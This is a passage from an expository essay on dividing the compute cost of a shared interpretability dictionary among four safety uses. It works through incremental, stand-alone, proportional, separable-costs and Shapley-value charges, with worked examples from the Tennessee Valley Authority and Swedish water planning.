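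If the laboratory is still planning, the relevant figure for each use is its incremental cost, which is the compute saved by dropping that use and keeping the other three. Dropping the harmful-request monitor (A), B or the dataset audit (C) saves nothing, because the audit for hidden objectives (D) needs every stage. Dropping D saves the 600 GPU-hours for the transcoders, which no other use needs.

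If the uses arrive one at a time, the laboratory can build only what each new use requires and charge that use for the added cost. Young imagines participants in a joint project signing up this way, each paying the cost it adds when it signs. If A comes first, it pays 120 for stage 1, and B then pays nothing. If D comes first, it pays the full 1,200 and the other uses pay nothing. If the dictionary has no separate stages, the first use always pays the full cost.

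| Meaning of marginal cost | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dictionary already exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incremental cost, other uses kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Order of arrival: A, B, C, D | 120 | 0 | 480 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Order of arrival: D, C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Arrival-order charges always have budget balance, because they assign each stage to exactly one use. But they depend on which use starts first. A and B need the same part of the dictionary, yet the monitor is charged 120 GPU-hours more if the monitoring team starts before the steering team than if it starts after. Averaging each use's charge over all possible orders removes this dependence and gives the Shapley value.

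Incremental charges don't depend on timing, but they add up to only 600 of the 1,200 GPU-hours. The other 600 went to stages 1 and 2, the only stages that more than one use needs. For example, C and D both need stage 2, so dropping just one of them would save none of that stage's GPU-hours, and neither is charged for them.

Large public works have the same problem. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, point out that when larger facilities are more cost-effective, the participants' marginal costs can add up to much less than the cost of the project. In their example of three towns that share a water supply, marginal costs cover $8.2 million of the $10.6 million total. The gap is larger in Young's figures for the Tennessee Valley Authority, where the incremental costs of navigation ($45.2 million), flood control ($33.8 million) and power ($111.0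 million) add up to $190.0 million, less than half the cost of the whole system.

### Who pays for the rest

In *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation*, a 1937 address to the Econometric Society, Hotelling (reprinted 1990) argued that society does best with "the sale of everything at marginal cost." A toll on a finished bridge keeps away some people who would benefit from crossing, although their crossing would cost almost nothing. Hotelling therefore wanted taxes on incomes, inheritances and the site value of land to cover the fixed costs of railways, waterworks and power plants. He rejected the common assumption that "every tub must stand on its own bottom", meaning that each industry must recover all its costs from its own customers.

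Public dictionaries are already funded roughly as Hotelling proposed. Google, rather than taxpayers, covered the fixed cost of Gemma Scope, and outside researchers pay only for their own experiments. This saves each of them from training a similar collection.

Coase (1946), in *The Marginal Cost Controversy*, tested the proposal on a simple case. Consumers live around a central market, each on a separate road, and a trip along a road costs the same however much the carrier brings. Carrying one more unit adds no cost, so under Hotelling's rule consumers would pay the market price of the goods and taxpayers would pay the carrier.

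Coase had three objections. Consumers would have no reason to consider what else the carrier could be doing, or to live closer to the market. Income would shift towards people who buy goods with high fixed costs. The income taxes needed for the subsidy would also distort choices, such as the one between work and leisure, so the policy might cause the same sort of loss it was meant to prevent.

The first objection carries over most directly to dictionaries. Duffy (2004), in *The Marginal Cost Controversy in Intellectual Property*, applies it to inventions and creative works, which, like dictionaries, are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to reuse. In Duffy's example, a firm is deciding whether to replace some of its labour with computers. If the government pays the fixed cost of software but not the cost of labour, the firm will computerise too much. Duffy calls the resulting demand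 false because, although the firm does need the software once it has reorganised, it might never have needed it at full prices. Similarly, a safety team with free dictionaries may build its tools around them instead of collecting labelled data. It will then need a new dictionary for the next model, and a developer who counts downloads can't tell whether the team would have chosen dictionaries if it had to pay for them.

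Hotelling and Coase also disagreed about how to find out whether something was worth building. Some people thought users should pay the fixed costs because their willingness to pay would show whether the project was worthwhile. Hotelling, as Coase quotes him, replied that "nothing could be more absurd." He thought it was an interesting question for historians whether an old railway had deserved its subsidy. For a new bridge, he thought planners could estimate the traffic and how much each kind of journey would save. Coase thought such estimates would be poor if nothing checked them. He argued that people forecast more carefully when they expect a test, and that they can't learn from past projects without knowing which ones were worth their cost.

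The running example shows how a bad investment can go unnoticed. Suppose the laboratory treats the dictionary as free in all four comparisons. The dictionary wins each one, and compared with the baselines it saves

35 + 90 + 280 + 750 = 1,155 GPU-hours.

But training the dictionary took 1,200 GPU-hours, so the laboratory would have used 45 fewer GPU-hours if it had never built one. None of the four comparisons could have shown this. Incremental charges wouldn't have helped, because D would still have won with a charge of 600.

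Hotelling's argument is hard to fault as advice on using something that already exists, but Coase objected to it as a guide to deciding whether to build it. To serve both purposes, he proposed charging each consumer one sum for the delivery trip and then the market price for each unit of goods. Extra units would stay cheap, but only consumers willing to pay for the trip would get a delivery. A laboratory could similarly charge each team a fixed fee for access to a dictionary and nothing for further experiments.

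This solution works in Coase's example because each road serves only one consumer, so it is clear who should pay for a trip. Coase mentions costs that many consumers share, and the question of whether there is any rational way to divide them, but sets the problem aside. The laboratory can't do that with a dictionary, because all four uses need stage 1 and the laboratory would still have to decide how much of that stage's cost to include in each team's fee.

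### Charging for everything a use needs

The case for charging the full cost starts from the premise that a comparison between methods should count all the work each one needs. If researchers could leave out preparation, they could make almost any method look efficient by doing more of the work in advance. For example, *PrefillShare* (2026) describes a system in which several specialised language models share the work of processing the same prompt. The system saves computation whenever the models run but requires extra fine-tuning beforehand. The paper reports both amounts, on the principle that a method which moves computation from serving to training "should account for both sides."

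Counting the preparation can change how methods rank on compute. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) presents SABER, a method that trains probes on a model's stored activations. SABER takes about 15 GPU-hours, including the one-off extraction of those activations. Two rival methods that fine-tune the model take about 72 and 13, so SABER uses slightly more compute than the second when extraction is counted. Once the activations are stored, training another probe takes only minutes, while the rivals have to repeat their full training whenever the dataset or settings change. A reader who knows both the total and the time per additional probe can work out which method needs less compute for one probe or for ten.

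A team that trains a dictionary and uses it only once counts all of the training time under any accounting rule. That time is sometimes short. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports that training a sparse autoencoder on one A100 GPU took 2.1 hours for GPT-2 Large and 8.2 hours for Gemma 2 2B. The monitor in the running example would still beat its probe with a charge of 8.2 GPU-hours, since its break-even charge is 35. But an autoencoder trained end to end, which requires sending gradients back through the language model, took 50 hours for the same Gemma model, and the monitor would lose with a charge of 50.

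Costs rise quickly for a team that needs more than one layer. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, researchers typically train a separate autoencoder for each layer, and often for several places within a layer. The survey describes computational cost as a major barrier to wider adoption and notes that this cost can limit autoencoders to some layers or models.

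Since the monitor never uses the transcoders or the other layers, a full charge should mean the stand-alone cost of each use: 120 for A, 120 for B, 600 for C and 1,200 for D. These charges add up to 2,040, or 840 more than the laboratory spent. They count stage 1 four times and stage 2 twice:

4 × 120 + 2 × 480 + 600 = 2,040

Each charge is correct for a laboratory with only that one use for the dictionary. Together, the charges equal the cost of four laboratories each training their own dictionary. Similarly, the stand-alone costs of the Tennessee Valley system's three purposes add up to $554.4 million, about a third more than the actual system cost.

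This double counting can make a worthwhile dictionary look like a waste. When A and B are each charged the full 120 GPU-hours, both do worse than their baselines, because their break-even charges are only 35 and 90. But those charges add up to 125, so a laboratory with just these two uses would save 5 GPU-hours by building stage 1. If it relied on full charging, it would decide not to build it.

Splitting the cost equally wouldn't save the project. Each use would pay 60, and A would be better off with its probe. B would then have to pay the full 120 and would drop out too. Charging A 32 and B 88 would keep both. Coase, following Hotelling, acknowledges the same weakness in charging everyone the average cost. If customers pay a price that covers all the costs, the product was worth supplying, but it may still have been worth supplying if they refuse, since charging different customers different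 prices might have raised enough money.

### Two tests for cross-subsidy

Regulators have to detect both kinds of error. A telephone company might overcharge for one service to keep the price of another artificially low, and to prove it, a regulator needs to know the most and the least that each service should bring in. Gerald Faulhaber defined such cross-subsidies by two tests in a 1975 article on pricing in public enterprises. The revenue from any service or group of services must not be more than its stand-alone cost or less than its incremental cost.

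*Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, by the ACCC, the country's competition regulator, explains that the stand-alone test identifies the source of a subsidy and the incremental test identifies its recipient. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 791.90 Subsidy Tests* puts the incremental test into a regulation. A service passes if its revenue at least equals its long-run incremental cost, and the same condition applies to groups of services.

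The clause about groups is essential because charges can pass the tests for every single use and still fail them for a group. Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, writes that people have often misunderstood and misapplied the tests, and an easy mistake is to check each service only on its own. Suppose the laboratory charges A and B 100 each, C 400 and D 600. The charges add up to 1,200, and every use pays at least its incremental cost and no more than its stand-alone cost. But A and B together pay 200 for a stage that costs 120, while C and D pay 1,000, although dropping both would save stages 2 and 3, which cost 1,080. A and B are therefore subsidising C and D by 80 GPU-hours.

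Because the charges add up to the total cost (budget balance), if one group of uses is charged more than its stand-alone cost, the remaining uses are charged less than their incremental cost by the same amount. The two tests are therefore equivalent.

Without budget balance, the stand-alone and incremental tests are no longer equivalent. Each extreme passes only one of them, so a researcher could defend either extreme by choosing the test it passes. Incremental charges satisfy the stand-alone test for every group, but C and D together are charged only 600 of their incremental cost of 1,080. Full charges satisfy the incremental test for every group, but the four uses together are charged 2,040 for a dictionary that costs 1,200.

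Fairness can also justify the stand-alone test for research tasks, where consent cannot. Young and colleagues note that the incremental test rests on fairness, so it applies even where the participants have no choice about cooperating. Because the two tests are equivalent under budget balance, the same reasoning supports the stand-alone test.

### What the core permits

The core is the set of budget-balanced charges that pass both tests. The idea is older than its name, which comes from game theory. Young quotes Ransmeier, an analyst of the Tennessee Valley project, who in 1942 set out the stand-alone test for single purposes and for groups of purposes.

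For the running example, the conditions reduce to a short list. No charge may be negative, and

A + B ≤ 120

A + B + C ≤ 600

A + B + C + D = 1,200

So A and B together pay at most the cost of stage 1, and A, B and C together pay at most the cost of stages 1 and 2. D must pay at least 600, the cost of the transcoders that only it needs.

A core doesn't always exist. Young gives a case with three participants in which serving any one costs 6, serving any two costs 7 and serving all three costs 11. No pair may pay more than 7. The limits for the three pairs add up to 21 and count each participant twice, so the three together can pay at most 10.5, less than the 11 needed. Sharing is still the cheapest option, since serving a pair and the third participant separately would cost 13. A dictionary might have costs like these if a small one could serve any two uses but all three needed a much wider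 one.

Young also reports that a core is guaranteed to exist if the cost a participant adds never increases as the group it joins gets larger. Nested stages satisfy this condition because, when a use joins a larger group, at least as many of its stages are already built.

Even where a core exists, it can be narrow. In the Tennessee Valley figures, navigation's share could be anything from $45.2 million to $163.5 million. Young then imagines an overrun that raises the cost of the full system to $515.0 million while smaller systems cost the same as before, which narrows navigation's range to between $147.6 million and $163.5 million. The range would also narrow for a laboratory that wasted compute on failed runs only when it tried to build the complete dictionary. Joint training would save less, leaving less room to disagree about how to divide the savings.

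In the running example, zero, incremental and full charges fail because they don't add up to 1,200. An equal split of 300 each does, but it charges A and B a combined 600 for a stage that costs 120, while charging D only half the cost of its own transcoders. Arrival-order charges meet all the conditions in every order. Charging D the full 1,200 may look unfair, but it is allowed because D would bear that cost if it built the dictionary alone.

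The core therefore excludes some charges but leaves more than one possible. The charge can be anything from 0 to 120 for A, 0 to 120 for B, 0 to 600 for C and 600 to 1,200 for D, although not in every combination. The break-even charges of 35, 90, 280 and 750 all fall inside these ranges. For every use in the example, whether the dictionary beats the baseline therefore depends on which charges in the core are chosen.

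## Charging in proportion to use, size or benefit

Organisations that share a cost often settle the matter with a proportional rule. They choose something they can measure, such as the number of users or the amount of use, and divide the cost in the same proportions. Accountants call the measured quantity the base. If wᵢ is the amount of the base that belongs to use i, the charge is

chargeᵢ = c(N) · wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

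These charges add up to c(N) whatever the base, so every proportional rule has budget balance.

### Why proportional rules are popular

Young reports a 1981 study in which 80% of the firms surveyed divided at least some of the cost of their management and service departments among their divisions. Insurers that sell several kinds of cover have to divide their operating costs among those kinds, and *An application of game theory cost allocation* calls the time they spend on this "absolutely startling."

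Accountants want data that somebody else can check, partly because they can be legally liable for errors in financial statements. Proportional rules suit them because an auditor can verify a count of queries from a log, whereas a stand-alone cost has to be estimated, since nobody built the separate dictionary. Young and colleagues suggest that a crude stand-in for benefit, such as a town's population, can be more persuasive than an estimate of the benefit because its figures are harder to dispute.

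A well-known example is the "postage-stamp" pipeline toll, under which every customer pays the same amount per unit of capacity, however far the gas travels. Salant and Watkins (1996), in *Cost-Allocation Principles for Pipeline Capacity and Usage*, consider this toll most appropriate when connecting a customer is the main expense, customers ship over similar distances, distance-based tolls would be costly to administer, and the system is too complex to trace each cost to a customer. A dictionary whose uses all needed the same layers would come close to meeting these conditions. The running example doesn't, because the audit for hidden objectives (D) needs ten times as much compute as the harmful-request monitor (A).

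### How much depends on the base

Suppose the monitor accounts for 70% of the queries to the dictionary, since it checks every request, while steering (B) accounts for 20% and the two audits (C and D) for 5% each. The table shows the charges on three bases, and which uses are charged more than their stand-alone cost.

| Base | A | B | C | D | Uses that pay too much |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
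| Equal shares | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | A alone and B alone (limit 120 each) |
| Query volume | 840 | 240 | 60 | 60 | A alone and B alone (limit 120 each) |
| Stand-alone cost | 70.6 | 70.6 | 352.9 | 705.9 | A and B together (141 against 120) |

All three rules fail the core test, and the monitor's charge varies almost twelvefold between them.

Charging by query volume gives the most extreme result. The monitor is charged seven times what it would cost to train stage 1 for the monitor alone, while D is charged a tenth of the cost of transcoders that only D needs. Training takes the same compute however often people query the dictionary afterwards. If the monitor's traffic doubled, its share would rise from 70% to 82% and its charge from 840 to 988, and B's charge would fall from 240 to 141, even though the laboratory had trained nothing new. A charge for each query also discourages queries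 that add little compute, as the toll on Hotelling's bridge discourages crossings. Volume is a sensible basis for dividing the compute used to run the dictionary, but the running example already counts that compute in each use's own cost.

Equal shares depend on what counts as one participant. Young describes a lecturer who flies from Washington to New York, Boston and Chicago for $540. If the three hosts split the fare equally, each pays $180, which is more than the $120 fare for a separate trip to New York. If the lecturer gives three talks in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago, the hosts could instead split the fare equally among the talks. Boston then pays $270, although a separate trip would cost $180. Chicago pays $90, although leaving it out would save $360. Similarly, a laboratory that split its monitor into two, one for cyberattacks and one for weapons, would raise the monitors'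 combined charge from 300 to 480.

Stand-alone cost is a better base because it reflects how much of the dictionary each use needs. It also guarantees that no single use is charged more than its own stand-alone cost, since sharing never costs more than building separately and c(N) is therefore at most the sum of the stand-alone costs. In the running example, each use is charged 1,200/2,040, or about 59%, of its stand-alone cost.

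With two participants, this guarantee is enough. Salant and Watkins give the case of two firms that could build separate pipelines for $11 million and $7 million, or a joint one for $15 million. Equal shares would charge the smaller firm $7.5 million, more than the $7 million it would pay alone. If the larger firm uses three times as much capacity, charging by capacity makes it pay $11.25 million, which is more than its own $11 million. Charging by stand-alone cost gives $9.17 million and $5.83 million, and both firms gain. With more participants, charging by stand-alone cost can still overcharge a group. The stand-alone costs of A and B both include the 120 for stage 1, so together they are charged 59% of 240, or about 142, for a stage that costs 120.

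Some authorities choose to accept such results. Salant and Watkins report that Alberta's energy regulator upheld a postage-stamp toll because it wanted to encourage gas development in remote areas, at the expense of customers with short routes. A laboratory could likewise decide that its monitoring budget should help pay for audits. That would be a funding decision, and the resulting charge would not help a reader judge whether the monitor does better with a dictionary or a probe.

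### The Tennessee Valley Authority's dams

A 1933 act required the Tennessee Valley Authority to divide the cost of the Muscle Shoals project and Norris Dam among flood control, navigation, fertiliser, national defence and hydroelectric power, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, a review of the agency's costs and benefits. Engineers can assign the cost of a generator to power and the cost of a lock to navigation, but the dam itself holds back water for several purposes at once, so the agency had to choose a rule for dividing the dam's cost.

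The agency investigated many methods and stated in 1938 that it had relied on judgment rather than any one formula. Young quotes the economist Ransmeier's reply that pure judgment had little to recommend it and resembled a "trance method" of valuation. Ransmeier also concluded that the agency had used a formula and then rounded the results.

The choice of formula matters less when each purpose also has substantial costs of its own, which stay the same under every rule. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) showed that even a large change in the division of the common cost had a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total. The choice matters much more in the running example, where the monitor's own cost is only 5 GPU-hours and its charge can be anything from 36 to 840, depending on the base.

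The agency's formula developed into the separable costs-remaining benefits method. The Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950) recommended this method for all federal projects with several purposes. Fredericks, in *Cost Allocations*, a presentation for planners at the US Army Corps of Engineers, still describes it as the preferred one. It works as follows:

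1. Planners estimate the benefit of each purpose. If a separate project could serve that purpose for less, they use the cost of the separate project instead. The result is the most the purpose should pay.
2. They calculate the purpose's separable cost, which is another name for its incremental cost. This is the least it should pay.
3. They subtract the separable cost from the figure in step 1 to get the remaining benefit.
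4. They subtract all the separable costs from the cost of the project. What is left is the joint cost.
5. They divide the joint cost in proportion to the remaining benefits, and add each purpose's share to its separable cost.

Fredericks works through the example of a $15 million project for flood protection, water supply and recreation. Leaving out flood protection would save $3 million, and leaving out either of the others would save $2 million, so the joint cost is the remaining $8 million. The benefits, after the adjustment in step 1, are $6 million, $8 million and $5 million. Subtracting each purpose's saving from its benefit leaves $3 million, $6 million and $3 million, so water supply is charged half of the joint cost and the other two a quarter each. Each purpose's total charge is its saving plus its share of the joint cost, which comes to $5 million for flood protection, $6 million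 for water supply and $4 million for recreation.

For a dictionary, the benefit to a use is its break-even charge.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Break-even charge | 35 | 90 | 280 | 750 | 1,155 |
| Stand-alone cost | 120 | 120 | 600 | 1,200 | |
| Lower of the two | 35 | 90 | 280 | 750 | 1,155 |
| Incremental cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Remaining benefit | 35 | 90 | 280 | 150 | 555 |
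| Share of the joint cost | 37.8 | 97.3 | 302.7 | 162.2 | 600 |
| Charge | 37.8 | 97.3 | 302.7 | 762.2 | 1,200 |

These charges look more reasonable than those based on volume, and D now pays for its transcoders. But A and B together still pay 135 for a stage that costs 120. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, explain why this can happen. The method uses only the costs of serving each participant alone, everyone together, and everyone but one. With four or more participants, it ignores the costs of serving groups in between, such as just A and B.

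Tijs and Driessen describe two related formulas that the Tennessee Valley Authority considered in the 1930s. Both also start with the incremental costs. One splits the remainder equally, which in the running example charges A, B and C 150 each and D 750, so A and B pay too much. The other divides the remainder in proportion to stand-alone cost minus incremental cost. It charges A and B 50 each, C 250 and D 850. This division is in the core, but Tijs and Driessen note that neither formula guarantees a division in the core.

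Every charge in the table also exceeds the break-even charge for its use. The Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee promised that no purpose would be charged more than its benefit, but it assumed that planners had already left out every part of the project that wasn't worth its cost. The laboratory in the running example has not left out such parts. Stages 2 and 3 take 1,080 GPU-hours and serve only C and D, but the break-even charges for C and D add up to 1,030.

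A special version of the method would have exposed the problem. When a facility serves only some purposes, the committee first divides its cost among those purposes. Only C and D need stage 2, which costs 480, but their remaining benefits are 280 and 150, a total of 430. The calculation can't continue without charging one of them more than its benefit, so a planner would see that the problem is building the later stages, not how the laboratory divides their cost.

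### Charges in proportion to benefit

A simpler rule leaves out the incremental costs and divides the whole shared cost in proportion to the break-even charges. In the running example this gives 36.4, 93.5, 290.9 and 779.2. A and B together are charged 130, so these charges are outside the core too. The rule is still appealing because it charges the most to the uses that gain most from the dictionary.

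As a way of comparing methods, however, this rule tells us nothing about any single use. Let bᵢ be the break-even charge of use i, and let B be the sum of all the break-even charges. Assume that each bᵢ is positive, since a use with a negative one would do better with its baseline even if the dictionary were free. The rule sets

chargeᵢ = c(N) · bᵢ / B

The dictionary wins use i if this is less than bᵢ. Dividing both sides by bᵢ leaves

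c(N) < B

This condition doesn't depend on i, so the dictionary beats the baseline on every use or on none. It is also the test for the whole programme, which requires the uses together to save more GPU-hours than training took. The running example falls short by 45 GPU-hours, so the dictionary loses on every use, with each charge 3.9% above its break-even charge. If training had taken 1,100 GPU-hours, the dictionary would have beaten the baseline on all four uses.

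If a researcher divides the cost this way and reports that the dictionary lost to a probe on harmful requests, the result therefore describes the programme as a whole. It would have been the same whether the baseline for that use was very cheap or very expensive.

The separable costs-remaining benefits method has the same weakness in the running example. The adjustment in step 1 changes nothing, so the method charges each use its incremental cost plus 600/555 times its remaining benefit. Because this multiple is above 1, every use is charged more than its benefit. The multiple would fall below 1 only if the programme as a whole saved compute.

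Calculating benefit-based charges also requires knowing the baseline's cost, which ties unrelated comparisons together. Suppose somebody finds a way to run D's test conversations for 600 GPU-hours instead of 800. D's break-even charge falls to 550, and its actual charge falls from 779 to 691. The charges for the other three uses rise to make up the difference. The monitor's charge goes from 36 to 44, although neither the monitor nor its probe has changed.

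The team responsible for D would also gain by merely claiming to have a cheaper baseline. In a chapter of Young's book, Theodore Groves considers a firm that provides a shared service, such as computing, and doesn't know how much its divisions want it. He proves that no rule can at once recover the exact cost, lead the divisions to report their true demand, and produce the best level of service. Query counts are harder to manipulate in this way, which is part of their appeal.

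### Water for southern Sweden

Young and colleagues compared several rules on a real problem, the water supply of 18 municipalities in the Skåne region of southern Sweden. They designed a system to meet the demand that planners in 1970 had forecast for 1980. Estimating the cost for each of the 262,143 possible combinations of municipalities was impractical, so they sorted the municipalities into six groups, putting together those that already shared pipes or lay close to each other. Serving the six groups separately would have cost 108.61 million Swedish kronor, and serving them together would have cost 83.82 million.

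The table names each group after its first or largest town and gives all amounts in millions of kronor.

| Group | Stand-alone cost | Incremental cost | Charge by population | Charge by demand | Separable costs-remaining benefits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ängelholm | 21.95 | 17.36 | 10.13 | 13.07 | 19.54 |
| Helsingborg | 17.08 | 9.85 | 21.00 | 16.01 | 13.28 |
| Kävlinge | 10.91 | 0.82 | 3.19 | 7.30 | 5.62 |
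| Lund | 15.88 | 6.40 | 8.22 | 6.87 | 10.90 |
| Malmö | 20.81 | 12.89 | 34.22 | 28.48 | 16.66 |
| Trelleborg | 21.98 | 14.06 | 7.07 | 12.08 | 17.82 |

Charging by population makes Malmö pay 34.22 million for water it could supply on its own for 20.81 million. Helsingborg also pays more than its stand-alone cost, while Ängelholm and Trelleborg pay far less than the cost of including them. Charging by demand reduces these gaps but still overcharges Malmö by more than a third. Malmö and Helsingborg have many inhabitants, but they also own the region's two lake-water systems, so they are cheap to supply. Ängelholm and Trelleborg are smaller and far from the lakes. A town's population has little to do with the cost of supplying it, just as query volume has little to do with which layers a use needs.

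Young and colleagues judged the rules by a list of principles, and the proportional rules broke four of them. They overcharged both single participants and groups. They could charge a participant for a joint project even if including that participant saved nobody anything. Their results also depended on whether the shared total included direct costs, which a town would have to bear in any case, such as the cost of its local pipes. A laboratory could easily include direct costs by mistake. The four uses in the running example have own costs of 85 GPU-hours in total. If the laboratory added these to the shared cost and charged by query volume, the monitor would be charged almost 60 of those 85 GPU-hours, although its own cost is only 5.

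The proportional rules did satisfy the principles of simplicity and monotonicity. A rule is monotonic if no participant pays less when the total cost rises.

The separable costs-remaining benefits method charged no single group more than its stand-alone cost, but it charged Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund a combined 29.80 million when the three could have built a system together for 27.26 million. The Shapley value also overcharged these three, but by only 0.43 million.

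The method wasn't monotonic either. When Young and colleagues added an overrun of 4 million to the cost of the full system, Kävlinge's charge fell by 0.16 million. The cost of the smaller systems didn't change, so the overrun raised the incremental cost of each of the six groups by the full 4 million. That added 24 million to the separable costs and reduced the joint cost from 22.4 million to 2.4 million. Kävlinge's separable cost rose by 4 million, but its share of the joint cost fell by slightly more. Failed runs while training the full dictionary could likewise lower the charge for one of a laboratory's uses.

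Young and colleagues concluded that a proportional rule may be preferable to the separable costs-remaining benefits method if the base seems fair and nobody disputes the figures. They were not surprised that the region's planners had chosen population as the base, because the alternatives required detailed forecasts of cost and demand that were unreliable or didn't exist.

IIASA's *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), the institute's summary of its own study, describes a possible way round this lack of information. Each group submits a sealed bid for joining the project, and the organiser selects the combination of groups whose bids exceed its cost by the most. The groups then revise their bids over several rounds, and those in the final project pay their last bid. In a trial, decision makers from the six groups knew only their own demand, yet within ten rounds their bids came within a fraction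 of 1% of a solution in the core. Teams in a laboratory could bid for a dictionary in the same way before anyone trained it. Researchers who compare methods in a paper have no such teams to ask, so they are more likely to use something they can count. A query log would give them figures that nobody disputes, but charging by queries is hard to call fair when the monitor is charged 840 GPU-hours for a dictionary and needs only a tenth of it.

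## Charging the Shapley value

The Shapley value depends only on the costs, so it requires no base such as traffic or population. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a general way to divide the results of a joint effort. It charges each use the cost that use adds when it arrives, averaged over all possible arrival orders, so no team gains or loses because of where it falls in the order.

### Averaging over arrival orders

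With n uses, the charge for use i is

chargeᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] · [c(S) − c(S without i)]

The sum covers every group S that includes i, and s is the number of uses in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which the rest of S comes before i and every other use comes after it. The second is the cost that i adds when it joins the rest of S.

Four uses can arrive in 24 orders. The cost that the dataset audit (C) adds, for example, depends on which uses arrived before it.

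| Uses that arrive before C | Number of orders | Cost that C adds |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6 | 600 |
| A only | 2 | 480 |
| B only | 2 | 480 |
| A and B | 2 | 480 |
| Any group that includes D | 12 | 0 |

The average over the 24 orders is (6 × 600 + 6 × 480) / 24 = 270. The harmful-request monitor (A) adds 120 in the quarter of orders where it comes first and nothing in the rest, so its charge is 30. Steering (B) needs the same part of the dictionary, so its charge is also 30. The charge for the audit for hidden objectives (D) is the remaining 870.

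At these charges, the dictionary beats the baseline for A (30 against a break-even charge of 35), B (30 against 90) and C (270 against 280), but loses to it for D (870 against 750).

### The four axioms

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, which game theorists call axioms. The first is budget balance.

Symmetry requires that two uses pay the same if they add the same cost to every group. A and B both need only stage 1, so they must pay the same, even though the monitor sends far more queries and B has a much more expensive baseline. As Young points out, this excludes any rule that also depends on size or rate of use.

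Under the null player axiom, a use is charged nothing if it adds nothing to the cost of any group, including a group of its own. A team that worked only with the model's own neurons, for instance, would owe nothing for the dictionary. The monitor has an incremental cost of zero, but it isn't a null player because serving it alone would cost 120.

Additivity requires each use's total charge to be the same whether the laboratory divides costs item by item or all at once. Suppose that 80 of the 120 GPU-hours for stage 1 went to running the language model and 40 to training the autoencoder. The laboratory could divide the two amounts separately, charging each use 20 and 10 GPU-hours, or divide the 120 at once and charge each use 30. Under additivity, an accountant can't change a use's total charge by moving an item from one heading to another.

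Together, these conditions also keep each use's own costs out of the other uses' charges, even after a mistake that distorts proportional charges. If the laboratory wrongly added the uses' own costs of 5, 10, 20 and 50 GPU-hours to the shared total, the Shapley charges would become 35, 40, 290 and 920, each higher than the correct charge by exactly that use's own cost.

### A shortcut for nested stages

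When each stage uses a fixed number of GPU-hours, the axioms give the charges without averaging. Treat stage 2 as a separate account of 480 GPU-hours. A and B never add to it, so their charge is zero. C and D affect it in the same way, so their charges are equal, and budget balance makes each one 240 GPU-hours. The same reasoning applies to the other stages, and additivity lets the laboratory add up the results.

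| Stage | Cost | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: one autoencoder | 120 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2: autoencoders for the other layers | 480 | 0 | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| 3: transcoders | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Charge | 1,200 | 30 | 30 | 270 | 870 |

The uses that need a stage split its cost equally. Airport economists proposed this rule for landing fees on practical grounds before Littlechild and Owen showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) that it produces the Shapley value. Thomson remarks in *Cost allocation and airport problems* (2014) that people new to the problem often come up with the rule themselves, and that ranchers commonly use it to share the upkeep of irrigation ditches. This is some evidence that people find the rule fair without having seen the axioms.

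The shortcut also works when the stages aren't nested. It requires only a fixed cost for each part and a list of the uses that need that part. Thomson describes the same rule for branching networks, such as roads that spread out from a central depot.

### Why the charges are in the core

In the running example, the arrival-order charges are in the core for every order. A and B together pay at most 120 in each of the 24 orders, so they pay at most 120 on average, and the same reasoning applies to every other group and its limit. The Shapley charges are these averages, so they are in the core too. A and B together pay 60, against a limit of 120. A, B and C together pay 330, against a limit of 600, and D pays 870, which is above its minimum of 600.

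This argument works whenever the cost that a use adds never rises as the group it joins grows. Without that condition, the Shapley value can overcharge a group, as it did slightly in southern Sweden. It also does so in Young's version of the Tennessee Valley figures with a cost overrun, where navigation and power together pay $380.1 million, although a system for just those two purposes would have cost $378.8 million. The Shapley value also gives an answer when there is no core. In Young's case of three participants who cost 6 alone, 7 in pairs and 11 together, each pays 3.67, so every pair pays 7.33, slightly more than the 7 that pair would cost on its own.

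### Monotonicity

Additivity is convenient for accountants but harder to defend as a principle of fairness. Young's alternative is an axiom called strong monotonicity. If a use adds at least as much cost to every group in one situation as in another, the axiom requires its charge to be at least as high in the first situation. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with budget balance and symmetry.

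In practice, a use's charge depends only on the costs it adds. If the laboratory could train the transcoders for 400 GPU-hours instead of 600, D's charge would fall from 870 to 670 and the other charges would stay the same. A cheaper baseline for D would change no charges, whereas under the benefit-based rule it raised the monitor's charge. Young was concerned with managers, because an accounting system rewards inefficiency if a division can lower its charge by letting its costs rise.

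Strong monotonicity doesn't determine how to record an overrun. In the Tennessee Valley example, only the cost of the complete system rises, by $102.4 million, and the Shapley value adds a third of that, $34.1 million, to each purpose's charge. Suppose the laboratory wastes 60 GPU-hours on failed transcoder runs. If it counts them as part of stage 3, they are all charged to D. If it records them as an overrun that occurs only when all four uses share the dictionary, each use's charge rises by 15. This brings the monitor's charge to 45, and the dictionary loses to the probe. Counting the runs in stage 3 is more accurate, since the laboratory would have risked the same failures building the transcoders for D alone.

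### Shubik's proposal for internal accounting

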